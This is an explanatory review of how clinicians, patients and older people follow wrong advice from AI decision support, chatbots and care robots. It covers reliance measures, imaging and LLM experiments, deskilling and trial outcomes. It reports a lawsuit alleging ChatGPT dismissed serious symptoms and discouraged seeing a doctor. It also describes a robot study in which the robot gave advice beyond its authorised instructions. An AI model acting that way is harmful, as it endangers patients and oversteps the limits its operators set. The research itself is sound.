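# Trust in AI advice in medicine and the care of older people: accepting wrong advice, and whether explanations help

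## What does it mean to accept a machine's advice too readily?

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician a diagnosis, a risk estimate or a recommendation about a particular patient. The most familiar example is the alert that appears when a doctor prescribes two drugs that interact badly. Newer systems use machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in many past cases and applies them to a new one. Often nobody, including the people who built the program, can explain why it produced a particular output. Patients, and older people living at home, now also get health advice from chatbots, voice assistants and robots, with no clinician in between.

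All of these systems make mistakes, so whoever receives the advice has to decide each time whether to follow it, and can err by accepting bad advice or rejecting good advice. Many designers have hoped that explanations would make both errors rarer. Testing this requires careful definitions, because researchers often use one word for different things, and a study that measures the wrong one can make a harmful tool look safe.

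### The systems and the people they advise

In breast screening, an image reader (a program that analyses scans or photographs) may suggest a BI-RADS category, the grade radiologists use for how suspicious a mammogram looks. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed radiologists such suggestions, some of them deliberately wrong.

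A risk score is a number calculated from a patient's record. A sepsis score, for instance, uses temperature, heart rate and blood results to estimate the chance that a hospital patient is developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When the score passes a threshold, the system alerts ward staff.

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, can advise a clinician during the consultation itself. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, tested an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It transcribes the conversation between doctor and patient as it happens and displays a changing list of possible diagnoses, with brief reasons and questions that the doctor might ask next. (The authors' affiliations include Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant.)

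Robots and voice assistants advise older people at home. A voice assistant might remind a woman with heart failure to take her tablets, and answer when she asks whether to double the dose after missing one. A doctor who doubts the advice can open the chart or order a test. The woman at home may have nothing to compare the answer with, so checking it takes her much more time and effort. Yarza Navarro-Schär's *When the Chatbot Becomes the Doctor* describes a lawsuit of this kind against OpenAI. A pastor from Florida alleges that ChatGPT repeatedly classed his symptoms as harmless and discouraged him from seeing a doctor, before he entered intensive care in July 2025 with a severe pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs.

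### Trust, reliance and automation bias

Trust is what a person believes or feels about an adviser, and reliance is whether the person then follows the advice. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (explainable AI), by Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022), uses Lee and See's 2004 definition of trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something.

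Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance means doing neither, which is demanding because it requires a person to tell correct advice from wrong advice in each case. A nurse may know that a tool errs in one case out of five, so that her trust matches its performance (Yarza Navarro-Schär and others call this calibrated trust), and still not know which cases it gets wrong.

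Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking the evidence oneself. Researchers first described it among aircraft crews. It is one cause of over-reliance, but people can accept wrong advice for other reasons, such as not knowing enough to see the mistake. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) cites studies in which people viewed all the information they needed and still accepted the wrong advice. An experiment that only counts accepted errors therefore cannot show whether people skipped the check or checked and missed the error. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* uses a related term, automation complacency, for the tendency to miss the errors of a system that has usually been reliable, especially when people are handling several tasks at the end of a shift.

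Automation bias produces errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. Lyell and colleagues tested for both in an experiment in which 120 medical students prescribed drugs on a simulated hospital system. Every scenario included one drug that the patient should not have received. The faulty version of the system gave no alert for that drug and a false alert for a safe one. A student who prescribed the dangerous drug made an error of omission, and one who left out the safe drug made an error of commission, even though acting on the advice meant not prescribing something.

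The distinction matters especially for explanations, because they accompany advice, and when a system fails to flag a problem there is often nothing on the screen to explain or doubt. An image-reading system that outputs "normal" falls somewhere in between, since it gives an answer, but one that can lead the person checking the image to stop looking. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* notes reports that automation bias is strongest in that situation.

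### Four forms of explanation

An explanation, in this field, is anything that a system displays with its advice to show why it gave it. Four forms are common.

- A confidence score is a number, such as 87%, that expresses how likely the output is to be right. It helps only if outputs with that score really do turn out right about 87% of the time.
- A heat map is a coloured overlay on an image that marks the parts which most affected the model's output. It shows where those parts lie, and leaves the viewer to work out what about them mattered.
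- Similar cases are earlier patients whose images or records resemble the present one, usually displayed with their confirmed diagnoses. The user judges whether the resemblance is a good one.
- A written rationale gives reasons in prose. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave radiologists two versions: a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, and a chain-of-thought explanation, which is a step-by-step rationale that a language model produces on the way to its answer.

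The form of an explanation can change what people do with the advice. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that showed similar cases made people more likely to accept correct advice, but also more likely to give up a correct answer of their own. In all four forms, an explanation is faithful only if it reports what actually produced the model's output. A rationale can be fluent and medically sensible but still unfaithful, and the reader usually cannot tell.

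### How researchers measure over-reliance

If a tool is right in 80 of 100 cases, a person who always follows it gets 80 right. A second person, who follows 90% of the right advice and 30% of the wrong advice, keeps 72 of the tool's right answers and rejects 14 of its 20 errors. She can get 86 right if she replaces every rejected error with the right answer.

That proviso carries a good deal of weight. On a yes-or-no question, rejecting a wrong answer automatically yields the right one. In an open diagnosis it does not, and a doctor who rightly distrusts the tool may still substitute a different mistake. The general sum is

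right answers = 80*r* + 20(1 − *w*)*c*

where *r* is the share of right advice that the person follows, *w* the share of wrong advice, and *c* the share of rejected errors that she replaces with the right answer. (The sum assumes one right answer per case, so that rejecting right advice always costs a point.) With *r* at 90% and *w* at 30%, she has to find the right answer in 8 of her 14 rejections just to match the person who never thinks about it at all.

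Adherence is the share of cases in which a person's final answer matches the machine's. Studies have to report it separately for right advice (*r*) and wrong advice (*w*). Adherence to wrong advice is the usual measure of over-reliance. Two more invented people show what happens when a study reports only a total.

| Person | Right advice followed (of 80) | Wrong advice followed (of 20) | Total agreement with the tool | Right answers, at most |
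|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows | 80 | 20 | 100 | 80 |
| Selective | 72 | 6 | 78 | 86 |
| Suspicious | 60 | 0 | 60 | 80 |
| Poor judge | 58 | 20 | 78 | 58 |

The person who always follows the tool and the suspicious person both score 80, although the first accepted all of the tool's errors and the second accepted none. Accuracy alone therefore cannot show over-reliance. Neither can the total number of times a person agreed with the tool, which was 78 for both the selective person and the poor judge.

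Some researchers add up the right advice that people followed and the wrong advice that they rejected, and call the total appropriate reliance. This is a better measure than plain agreement, but it can still mislead when the tool is mostly right. Suppose an explanation persuades the selective person to follow all of the right advice and half of the wrong advice. Her total rises from 86 to 90, but the errors she accepts also rise, from 6 to 10. If those 10 errors include missed cancers, the higher total is a poor guide to whether to keep the explanation. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a milder case, in which explanations raised the overall score by 2 to 4 percentage points although people rejected wrong advice no more often than before.

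Even the rate at which people follow wrong advice overstates the machine's influence, because people sometimes make the same mistakes without help. Cusacovich and colleagues accounted for this by running their assistant in the background of some consultations, where the doctor could not see it. Doctors' first diagnoses matched its wrong suggestions in 39% of those consultations, compared with 56% when the suggestions were visible, so most of that agreement would probably have occurred anyway. The difference between the two figures was statistically inconclusive. Lyell and colleagues likewise compared faulty alerts with a condition that had no alerts. Without such a comparison, researchers can measure how often people agreed with an error, but not how often the machine caused it.

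The other solution is a human-first order, in which the person commits to an answer, sees the machine's, and may then revise her own. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found a stepwise procedure like this in 20 of them. It lets researchers distinguish a person who was wrong from the start from one who abandoned a right answer, whereas the simpler count treats them the same. Schemmer and colleagues introduced two measures in 2023 that build on this procedure, and *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines them as fractions. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases with a wrong first answer and right advice in which the person switched to the right answer. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases with a right first answer and wrong advice in which she kept her answer.

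If the selective person was right at first in 12 of the tool's 20 error cases and gave up 2 of those answers, her relative self-reliance is 10 out of 12, or 83%. In the other 4 of the 6 errors she accepted, her own answer was already wrong before she saw the advice. But people who have just written down an answer may be inclined to defend it, so these experiments could understate over-reliance on a ward where the machine's output is on the screen from the start. Raees and Papangelis also note that 20 of their 22 studies used lay participants, who had no professional stake in the task.

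Many studies measure trust with questionnaires, which are easier to run than observing what people do. Scharowski and colleagues compare two experiments that were both described as measuring trust. Lai and Tan counted how often people went along with the machine's prediction, while Cheng and colleagues used a survey. If two such studies reach different conclusions about whether explanations raise trust, the reason may be that they measured different things. People's stated attitudes affect their behaviour, but so do workload, self-confidence and the risks of the task. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), self-reported reliance correlated with following the advice at 0.425, so it accounted for about 18% of the variation between people.

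A general rating of trust doesn't distinguish between correct and wrong advice. Asking for a rating after each recommendation solves this problem, but people may still accept advice they trust less. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), 68 nurses and physicians gave wrong recommendations lower trust ratings but still accepted half of them.

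Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) also argue, in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, that the case-by-case definition of over-reliance is itself faulty because it can lead to contradictory conclusions. For example, a person might follow 76 of a tool's 80 right recommendations and 18 of its 20 wrong ones, and correct the 2 errors she rejects. She gets 78 cases right. Since 18 of her 22 mistakes came from following the tool, she seems to have relied on it too much. But she would have got 80 right by following it every time, which suggests she relied on it too little.

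Guo and colleagues define reliance as the probability that a person follows the machine when the two disagree. A person over-relies if she follows it more often than a perfectly rational decision-maker with the same information would. They separate the points she loses by following the machine too often or too seldom overall from those she loses by following it in the wrong cases. They measure the second loss by comparing her with an ideal decision-maker who follows the machine exactly as often as she does but picks the best cases. Knowing the tool's error rate can help a clinician decide how often to defer to it, but only information about the patient in front of her can help her decide when, and an explanation might supply some of that information.

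Their objection is fair, and it means that accepting an error is not always a lapse of judgement. Someone who would get 60 cases right alone is right to follow a tool that gets 80, even though she will accept some errors. But the simpler count is still useful in medicine, because the patient bears the consequences of an accepted error whether or not accepting it was reasonable. It is also rarely used. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, reviewed 45 studies of health professionals using AI decision support. Thirty-three measured performance, mostly as accuracy, and 20 measured attitudes such as trust. Two measured clinicians' behaviour by their agreement with wrong advice.

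## How often do clinicians follow wrong advice from a machine?

In two well-known experiments with medical images, clinicians who saw wrong advice gave a wrong answer about half the time or more. It is harder to tell how many of those mistakes the advice caused, because both experiments compared wrong advice with right advice rather than with no advice.

The problem, known as automation bias, is older than machine learning. In 2012, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt published a systematic review of how often it occurs in health care, what influences it and what reduces it. Most recent experiments involve systems that give advice on a scan or a whole case.

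### Wrong suggestions about medical images

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested BI-RADS category. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had invented the product and chosen the suggestions themselves. They made the first 10 correct, so that the system would seem credible, and 12 of the remaining 40 wrong. Inexperienced readers picked the right category for 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures for very experienced readers were 82.3% and 45.5%. AuntMinnie's news report on the study, *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI*, adds that inexperienced readers were the most likely to accept a category that was too high. In a screening clinic, that mistake could mean calling healthy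 women back for more tests.

The fall from 79.7% to 19.8% overstates the harm of a wrong suggestion, because it also includes the benefit of a right one. For example, if a reader would get 60% right alone, a right suggestion adds about 20 points and a wrong one takes away about 40, but the gap between the two results is about 60.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) did include unaided readings. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. On some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there. The table shows the results alongside those of the mammogram study.

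| Readers | Mammograms rated correctly: right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly: wrong suggestion | Brain scans rated clear: no AI | Same scans rated clear: false AI finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

The inexperienced readers rated the brain scans clear in 19 of 30 readings on their own, but in only 7 of 30 when the screen showed a false AI finding. The very experienced readers rated them clear in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the false finding. But 30 readings from a few people are too few to show that experience removes the effect, and in the mammogram study it clearly did not.

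AI can also give wrong advice by failing to flag a problem. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an eye-tracking study by Taib and colleagues (2026), in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service (NHS) interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately filled the test set with errors. But it compared the same readers with and without AI, and it suggests that when the AI leaves an image unmarked, readers can miss cancers they would otherwise have found.

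None of these experiments shows that clinicians defer to machines more than to each other. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Do as AI say* by changing only the label on the advice. They showed 138 radiologists and 127 physicians from internal and emergency medicine eight chest X-rays, each with a short case history and a suggested diagnosis. For each participant, two of the eight suggestions were wrong. Human experts had written all the suggestions, but some participants, chosen at random, read that the advice came from an AI system, and the rest read that it came from an experienced radiologist.

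Radiologists rated the same advice as poorer when it was labelled as coming from AI, but they followed it about as often, and the label made no significant difference to their diagnoses. It made no significant difference to the other physicians' ratings or diagnoses.

About 28% of the radiologists misdiagnosed both cases with wrong advice, and 28% got both right. Among the other physicians, 42% misdiagnosed both and 17% got both right. These shares imply that radiologists were wrong in about half of the cases with wrong advice, and the other physicians in about 62%. Some of the X-rays were difficult. Wrong advice led to many errors, for instance, in cases where readers needed to look behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, areas they often overlook. The physicians were also less confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones, so many of them seem to have had some doubt but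 not acted on it.

Gaube and colleagues suggest that being given a diagnosis leads people to look for features that fit it. If so, part of what researchers call automation bias is a more general readiness to accept answers supplied by others. In practice, though, a machine offers a diagnosis for every patient, often before the doctor has looked, whereas doctors usually consult a colleague after forming a view.

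### Wrong advice from a language model

Doctors can usually choose whether to ask a chatbot for advice. In a randomised trial, Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested whether physicians who have that choice, and who have had training in AI, still follow the chatbot's errors. They published the trial as a preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, in 2025 and in the journal *NEJM AI* in 2026.

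The 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour AI course covering what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) alongside the usual reference sources. Half of the physicians could see the unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

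Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group each came from. They scored the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. According to the preprint, the group with unaltered advice averaged 84.9% and the group with planted errors averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The participants' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the group with unaltered advice and 76.1% in the other group, and the difference after adjustment was 18.3 percentage points.

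These averages probably understate the effect of a single wrong recommendation, because both groups received unaltered advice on three of the six cases. If the scores average all six cases and the whole loss came from the other three, the loss was about 28 points per altered case. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who did was probably even larger.

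Other features of the trial raise the estimate. The comparison group received good advice, so part of the gap between the groups comes from the help that advice provided. The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?*, also describes a scoring system designed to detect uncritical acceptance of errors. A general measure of diagnostic quality might have shown a smaller difference.

Physicians in the trial had received 20 hours of instruction, some of it on judging a model's output, and were free to ignore the model, but they were still liable to make mistakes by following its advice. This does not prove that training is ineffective, because all of the participants had taken the course and nobody knows how untrained physicians would have done.

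### When patients' outcomes contradict the machine

In the experiments so far, clinicians could catch an error only by using their own knowledge. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) also let participants catch errors by watching what happened to the patients. They ran two experiments with a total of 223 people who said they worked as doctors, recruited through the online survey platform Prolific.

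Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. The instructions described an AI system that had classified every patient as either highly or less sensitive to a new drug, with 30 patients in each class. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The classification was worthless because the drug had the same effect in both classes.

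In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians gave it to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of those labelled less sensitive. About 13 of the 30 patients labelled less sensitive therefore went untreated, and treating them would have produced six or seven more recoveries. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both classes, since the drug raised the recovery rate by 50 percentage points. The physicians gave it 69.5 for the highly sensitive class and 51.0 for the other.

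In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect. Seventy per cent of patients recovered whether they took it or not, so the correct effectiveness rating was zero. The physicians still gave it to 78% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 37% of the others, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second.

The physicians' own choices may help explain why they learned so little. In the first experiment they left only about 3 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, so they rarely saw how those patients did without the drug. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because in the second experiment they treated about 11 of the "less sensitive" patients and left 19 untreated, enough for a rough comparison, and still rated a useless drug at 47.

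The AI caused only part of that mistake. People often credit a useless treatment when most patients get better anyway, and the experiment had no group that treated patients without labels. About 70% of treated patients recovered, so some physicians who gave ratings near 70 may have reported the recovery rate instead of the drug's effect. In both experiments, the classification itself produced a gap of about 20 points between the two classes.

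The physicians arguably behaved sensibly, since they knew nothing about the disease, had no medical history to consult, and had no reason to think that the AI was untested. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* concedes that deferring to a classification may be reasonable in those conditions, but argues that the recovery rates should at least have changed the physicians' ratings of the drug. That seems right, although the task was very different from clinical practice. It gave the physicians very little information, and a doctor would rarely see 60 similar patients in a row and learn each outcome immediately.

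### Which explanations have researchers tested?

Low expertise in the task is the best-supported cause of following wrong advice. The less expert groups did worse with wrong advice in the mammogram, aneurysm and chest X-ray studies, and Jackson and colleagues found two studies in which experts were less likely to follow it. But of 11 studies on how expertise affects clinicians' use of AI advice in general, four found that experts followed it less often and seven found no clear relationship. Expertise doesn't guarantee protection, since over a quarter of Gaube's radiologists failed on both wrong suggestions, but Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports an experiment in which wrong advice didn't reduce physicians' accuracy. Confidence may explain some of the difference, since clinicians who were less sure of their first answer switched to the machine's more often.

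Early correct advice could plausibly make clinicians more likely to follow wrong advice later, but there is little direct evidence that it does. Dratsch and colleagues began with 10 correct suggestions to build credibility, but every participant saw them, so the study cannot show what difference they made. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging*, a review, describes an experiment that varied the order in which physicians saw right and wrong diagnostic suggestions. The order did not affect how readily they accepted later suggestions. It is unclear from the review whether the suggestions came from a machine, and a short experiment is a weak test of trust that builds over months of reliable service.

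Jackson and colleagues describe a study that put clinicians under a time limit. Without AI, their diagnoses got worse. With AI, they relied on its advice and did as well as colleagues who had no limit. Although this reliance helps when the advice is right, the result suggests it could do harm when the advice is wrong. In an editorial quoted in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, Khera and colleagues predict such harm as a likely consequence of busy clinics, but they don't present it as a finding.

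People most often attribute trust in a language model's wrong advice to its fluent wording, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no direct test of this explanation among clinicians. Qazi and colleagues planted errors in fluent recommendations but did not compare them with versions in plain or clumsy prose. Jackson and colleagues report one study in which clinicians agreed more often with advice phrased as an instruction than with a neutral description, but this difference concerns how firmly the advice was put, not how well it was written.

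The evidence conflicts on whether clinicians' attitudes to AI affect how they respond to its advice. Jackson and colleagues found that clinicians with a negative view of AI were generally less likely to accept its recommendations. In the first experiment by Vinas and colleagues, neither the physicians' general attitude to AI nor how reliable they thought this system was significantly affected whom they treated.

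### Rejecting advice that was right

Clinicians can also fail to benefit from good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to work through complex written cases with conventional resources, either alone or with GPT-4. The median score was 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it, a difference that was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from 4 points worse to 8 points better). GPT-4 on its own scored 92%.

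Under-reliance may not explain the whole gap between 76% and 92%. The physicians wrote their own prompts, so many of them may never have seen answers as good as those the model gave when the researchers prompted it. Goh and colleagues suggest poor prompting as one cause, along with physicians sticking to their first idea and dismissing correct suggestions that contradicted it. They didn't test any of these explanations.

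Jackson and colleagues note similar behaviour in some real deployments in hospitals and clinics, where clinicians rejected recommendations that conflicted with their initial judgement and patients' outcomes did not change. This under-reliance is harder to notice than an accepted error, because the patient gets the same care as they would have without the machine.

Doctors may over-rely and under-rely on AI for the same reason. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that checking a complete diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one, so physicians cannot easily tell when to accept it. If so, they will follow some bad advice and reject some good advice, whatever they think of AI in general. This explanation fits the results of the trials by Qazi and Goh, although neither trial tested it.

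### Does using AI erode the skill needed to check it?

To overrule a machine, a clinician has to be able to do the task without it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied whether that ability declined at four Polish centres after they introduced AI into colonoscopy. The software marks possible growths on the video while the doctor examines the bowel. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after.

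*Augmentation or erosion?* measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer). The rate fell from 28.4% of 795 procedures to 22.4% of 648. This drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) amounts to roughly one more patient in 17 whose adenomas went unfound. All 19 doctors were experienced, and the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for other differences between the procedures.

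The study was not randomised, so something else may have changed between the two periods. Patients could have differed, for example, particularly if doctors tended to use AI only for some kinds of patient. Three months is also too short to show a lasting loss of skill. The doctors may have grown used to prompts and searched less carefully, a habit that is perhaps easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

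The researchers also did not measure whether the doctors had become worse at catching the AI's mistakes. They measured detection with the AI switched off, and it is reasonable but untested to infer from this that the doctors would also miss more of the AI's mistakes. The software appears to help while it is running. In a randomised trial of 685 patients by Repici and colleagues, it raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. Any loss of skill could harm patients whose doctor has to work without the software, or whose adenoma the software misses.

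### From test cases to patients

Studies with simulated errors show that clinicians are susceptible to wrong advice, but they are little help in estimating how many patients come to harm, which depends partly on how often a tool is wrong. The advice was wrong in 12 of 40 cases in the main part of the mammogram study, in two of eight X-rays, and in three of six of Qazi's vignettes. If clinicians accept half of a tool's errors, they accept 150 errors per 1,000 patients when the tool is wrong in 30% of cases, and 10 when it is wrong in 2%.

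The share of wrong advice that clinicians accept may also differ from half in practice. Frequent errors could make participants suspicious, so an experiment could underestimate how readily people accept a rare error from a tool they have used for years. Participants also know that no patient will suffer if they are wrong, which could make them less careful than they are at work. In a hospital, a second reader or a follow-up test may catch the mistake. It is hard to say whether these differences raise or lower the results overall.

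Some evidence comes from electrocardiogram (ECG) machines in clinical use, which record the heart's electrical activity and often print an automatic interpretation. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of ECGs that the software had wrongly interpreted as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of the cases, and in 10% of them patients received unnecessary drugs to control the rhythm or prevent clots. This is direct evidence that over-reliance can affect patients, since drugs that prevent clots can cause serious bleeding. The acceptance rate was much lower than in most of the experiments.

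Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, a sepsis score, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When Wong and colleagues (2021) checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis and that about 88% of its alerts were false. They did not measure how staff responded, so the study cannot show how many patients were harmed. But when so many alerts are false, clinicians who ignore most of them are not necessarily relying on the model too little. The study also shows that a poor tool's faults can go unnoticed for a long time when each clinician sees only one alert at a time.

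*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a more reassuring result from a randomised trial of a chatbot called PreA in real care. The researchers compared the clinical notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help with the notes of those who did not. A statistical classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and there was no significant difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. The researchers take this as evidence that physicians were not simply adopting the chatbot's assessments. However, the notes could be similar overall even if physicians followed the few assessments that were wrong, and the trial did not deliberately introduce errors to test this.

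The strongest evidence about patients comes from breast screening. In Sweden, the MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported mammogram reading or the usual reading by two radiologists. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. If radiologists had been overlooking many cancers because the AI had not flagged them, more cancers should have appeared between screening rounds. The rate of these interval cancers was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, with a confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more with AI.

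MASAI is consistent with the eye-tracking study. Readers may still have been more likely to miss a cancer when the AI missed it, but have found more than enough extra cancers with its help to make up for this. The trial measured only the net effect of the whole programme. It covered one programme with one AI system, and did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many women were treated for cancers that would never have harmed them.

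Legal claims may eventually provide details of individual cases. NHS Resolution handles negligence claims against the health service in England. In a September 2026 opinion article that *Augmentation or erosion?* cites, Sokol reported that NHS Resolution had received its first claims identifying AI use in a patient's care as a possible factor. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, has also received referrals about doctors' misuse of AI.

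## Do older people and care staff follow wrong advice from robots?

In a simulation of taking medicines, older people missed doses and took wrong ones more often than younger people because they relied on a faulty reminder system. The system was a computer program, not a robot. Researchers who put older people in a room with a real robot have mostly asked how much they trust it, so it is unclear whether they would take the wrong tablet on its advice. Nurses on a labour ward rejected nearly nine in ten poor suggestions about work they knew well.

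### A medication aid that makes mistakes

In *A Model of Trust and Reliance of Automation Technology for Older Users*, Ho, Kiff and colleagues describe an experiment in which Ho gave older and younger people a simulated course of medicines to manage. A computer told them which medicines to take, when, and at what dose, and Ho varied how reliable it was. When it failed, it either gave no reminder or stated the wrong dose, so participants could make errors of omission and of commission.

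The older participants were more likely than younger ones to miss a medicine when no reminder came, and to take the wrong dose when the computer told them to. They also trusted the computer more. These errors were most common when the computer was highly reliable, but they were still frequent when it was right only 67.5% of the time.

Ho and colleagues tentatively argue that reminder systems for older people should be very reliable, despite the concern that users may stop thinking. They could be right, because a more reliable system can lead to fewer mistakes even if users accept a larger share of its errors. For example, if a system that is right 67.5% of the time gives 200 instructions, it makes 65 errors, and a user who accepts 40% of them makes 26 mistakes. A system that is right 95% of the time makes 10 errors in 200 instructions, and a user who accepts 80% of them makes 8 mistakes.

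Older participants tended to look at the computer more often than younger ones did and still made more errors, so inattention does not seem to explain the results. Ho and colleagues suggest that the cause is working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. Someone who cannot remember the list of medicines has to keep looking back at the display and has nothing to compare its instructions with. If that is right, telling older users to pay more attention would help little, and a printed list of the correct doses might help more.

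People who have taken the same tablets for years may spot a wrong dose more easily than Ho's participants, who were managing an invented prescription. But prescriptions change, often after a stay in hospital, and a patient with a new one may be little better at spotting a wrong dose than those participants were.

### Robots that advise on supplements

NAO is a humanoid robot about 57 centimetres tall that researchers often use in studies of health care and education. In *Friendly but Faulty*, Giorgi, Tirotto and colleagues (2022) sat 17 people, most of them over 60, opposite a NAO in a University of Plymouth laboratory furnished as a living room. A blue pill labelled for daytime and a red pill labelled for night were on the table, and the researchers had told everyone which was which.

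For ten of the 17, the robot announced that it was time for the daytime supplement, pointed to the red pill and asked whether the instruction was clear. It then corrected itself. For the other seven, it pointed to the blue pill from the start. The researchers also used two versions of the robot. The warm version offered a handshake, commented on the person's mood and expressed remorse for its mistake, while the cold version was polite and impersonal.

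Afterwards, participants rated their trust in the robot from 1 to 5. The average was 3.12 with the error and 3.67 without it.

| Robot's manner | Average trust without the error | Average trust with the error |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | 4.11 (3 people) | 3.12 (4 people) |
| Cold | 3.33 (4 people) | 3.11 (6 people) |

The warm manner appeared to raise trust only when the robot made no mistake, but each figure in the table comes from three to six people. Even the overall gap of 0.55 points between the error and no-error groups could easily be due to chance, since its standard error is roughly 0.47.

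The robot asked participants whether its instruction was clear, and they could then object or go along. Giorgi and colleagues filmed their reactions to the error and classed them as positive, negative or neutral, but did not report how many participants would have taken the red pill. The labels also made this mistake unusually easy to see.

In 2023 the same group published an experiment in which the robot gave advice that nobody had authorised. Thirty people aged 60 to 80 took part, ten of whom had been in the pilot. An actor playing a pharmacy dispenser gave each of them two boxes of supplements, chosen to suit symptoms they had ticked on a questionnaire, and introduced the robot as a professional adviser on the products. The robot answered participants' questions about those two supplements, then asked half of the participants to fetch a third from the cabinet.

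The advice to take a third supplement was not false. The product matched the symptoms that the participant had reported, and the robot took its answers from a fixed collection of facts based on NHS guidance. So the experiment tested whether older people would accept a robot that went beyond its instructions, and could not test whether they would notice a mistake. (Outside the laboratory, an unauthorised supplement could still do harm, for instance by interacting with a prescribed drug.)

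Participants rated their trust in a robot's advice on supplements from 1 to 7, before and after the session. Trust did not change significantly or differ significantly between the two groups. But with 15 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. The estimated gap between the groups was about a quarter of a point, with a confidence interval from 1.2 points in one direction to 0.7 in the other.

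All 15 people who heard about the third supplement asked the robot for more information. On average, they leaned towards agreeing that they would have taken it if it had been real. The researchers call this compliance, but the question was hypothetical, and they had told everyone not to swallow anything. Most participants reported little discomfort at receiving advice from a robot, although these answers varied more than those about taking the supplement.

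The session also seems to have made participants warier of robots that advise on prescription medicines. Trust in such advice fell by about 0.7 points overall. It fell from 4.47 to 3.53 among people whose robot kept to the dispenser's instructions, and by a statistically insignificant 0.53 among those whose robot added a suggestion. These two falls did not differ significantly from each other, so the data do not establish that adding a suggestion helped preserve trust. The researchers speculate that it did, because a robot that volunteers advice looks more expert. That would be worrying, since it would mean that overstepping helps a robot keep people's trust.

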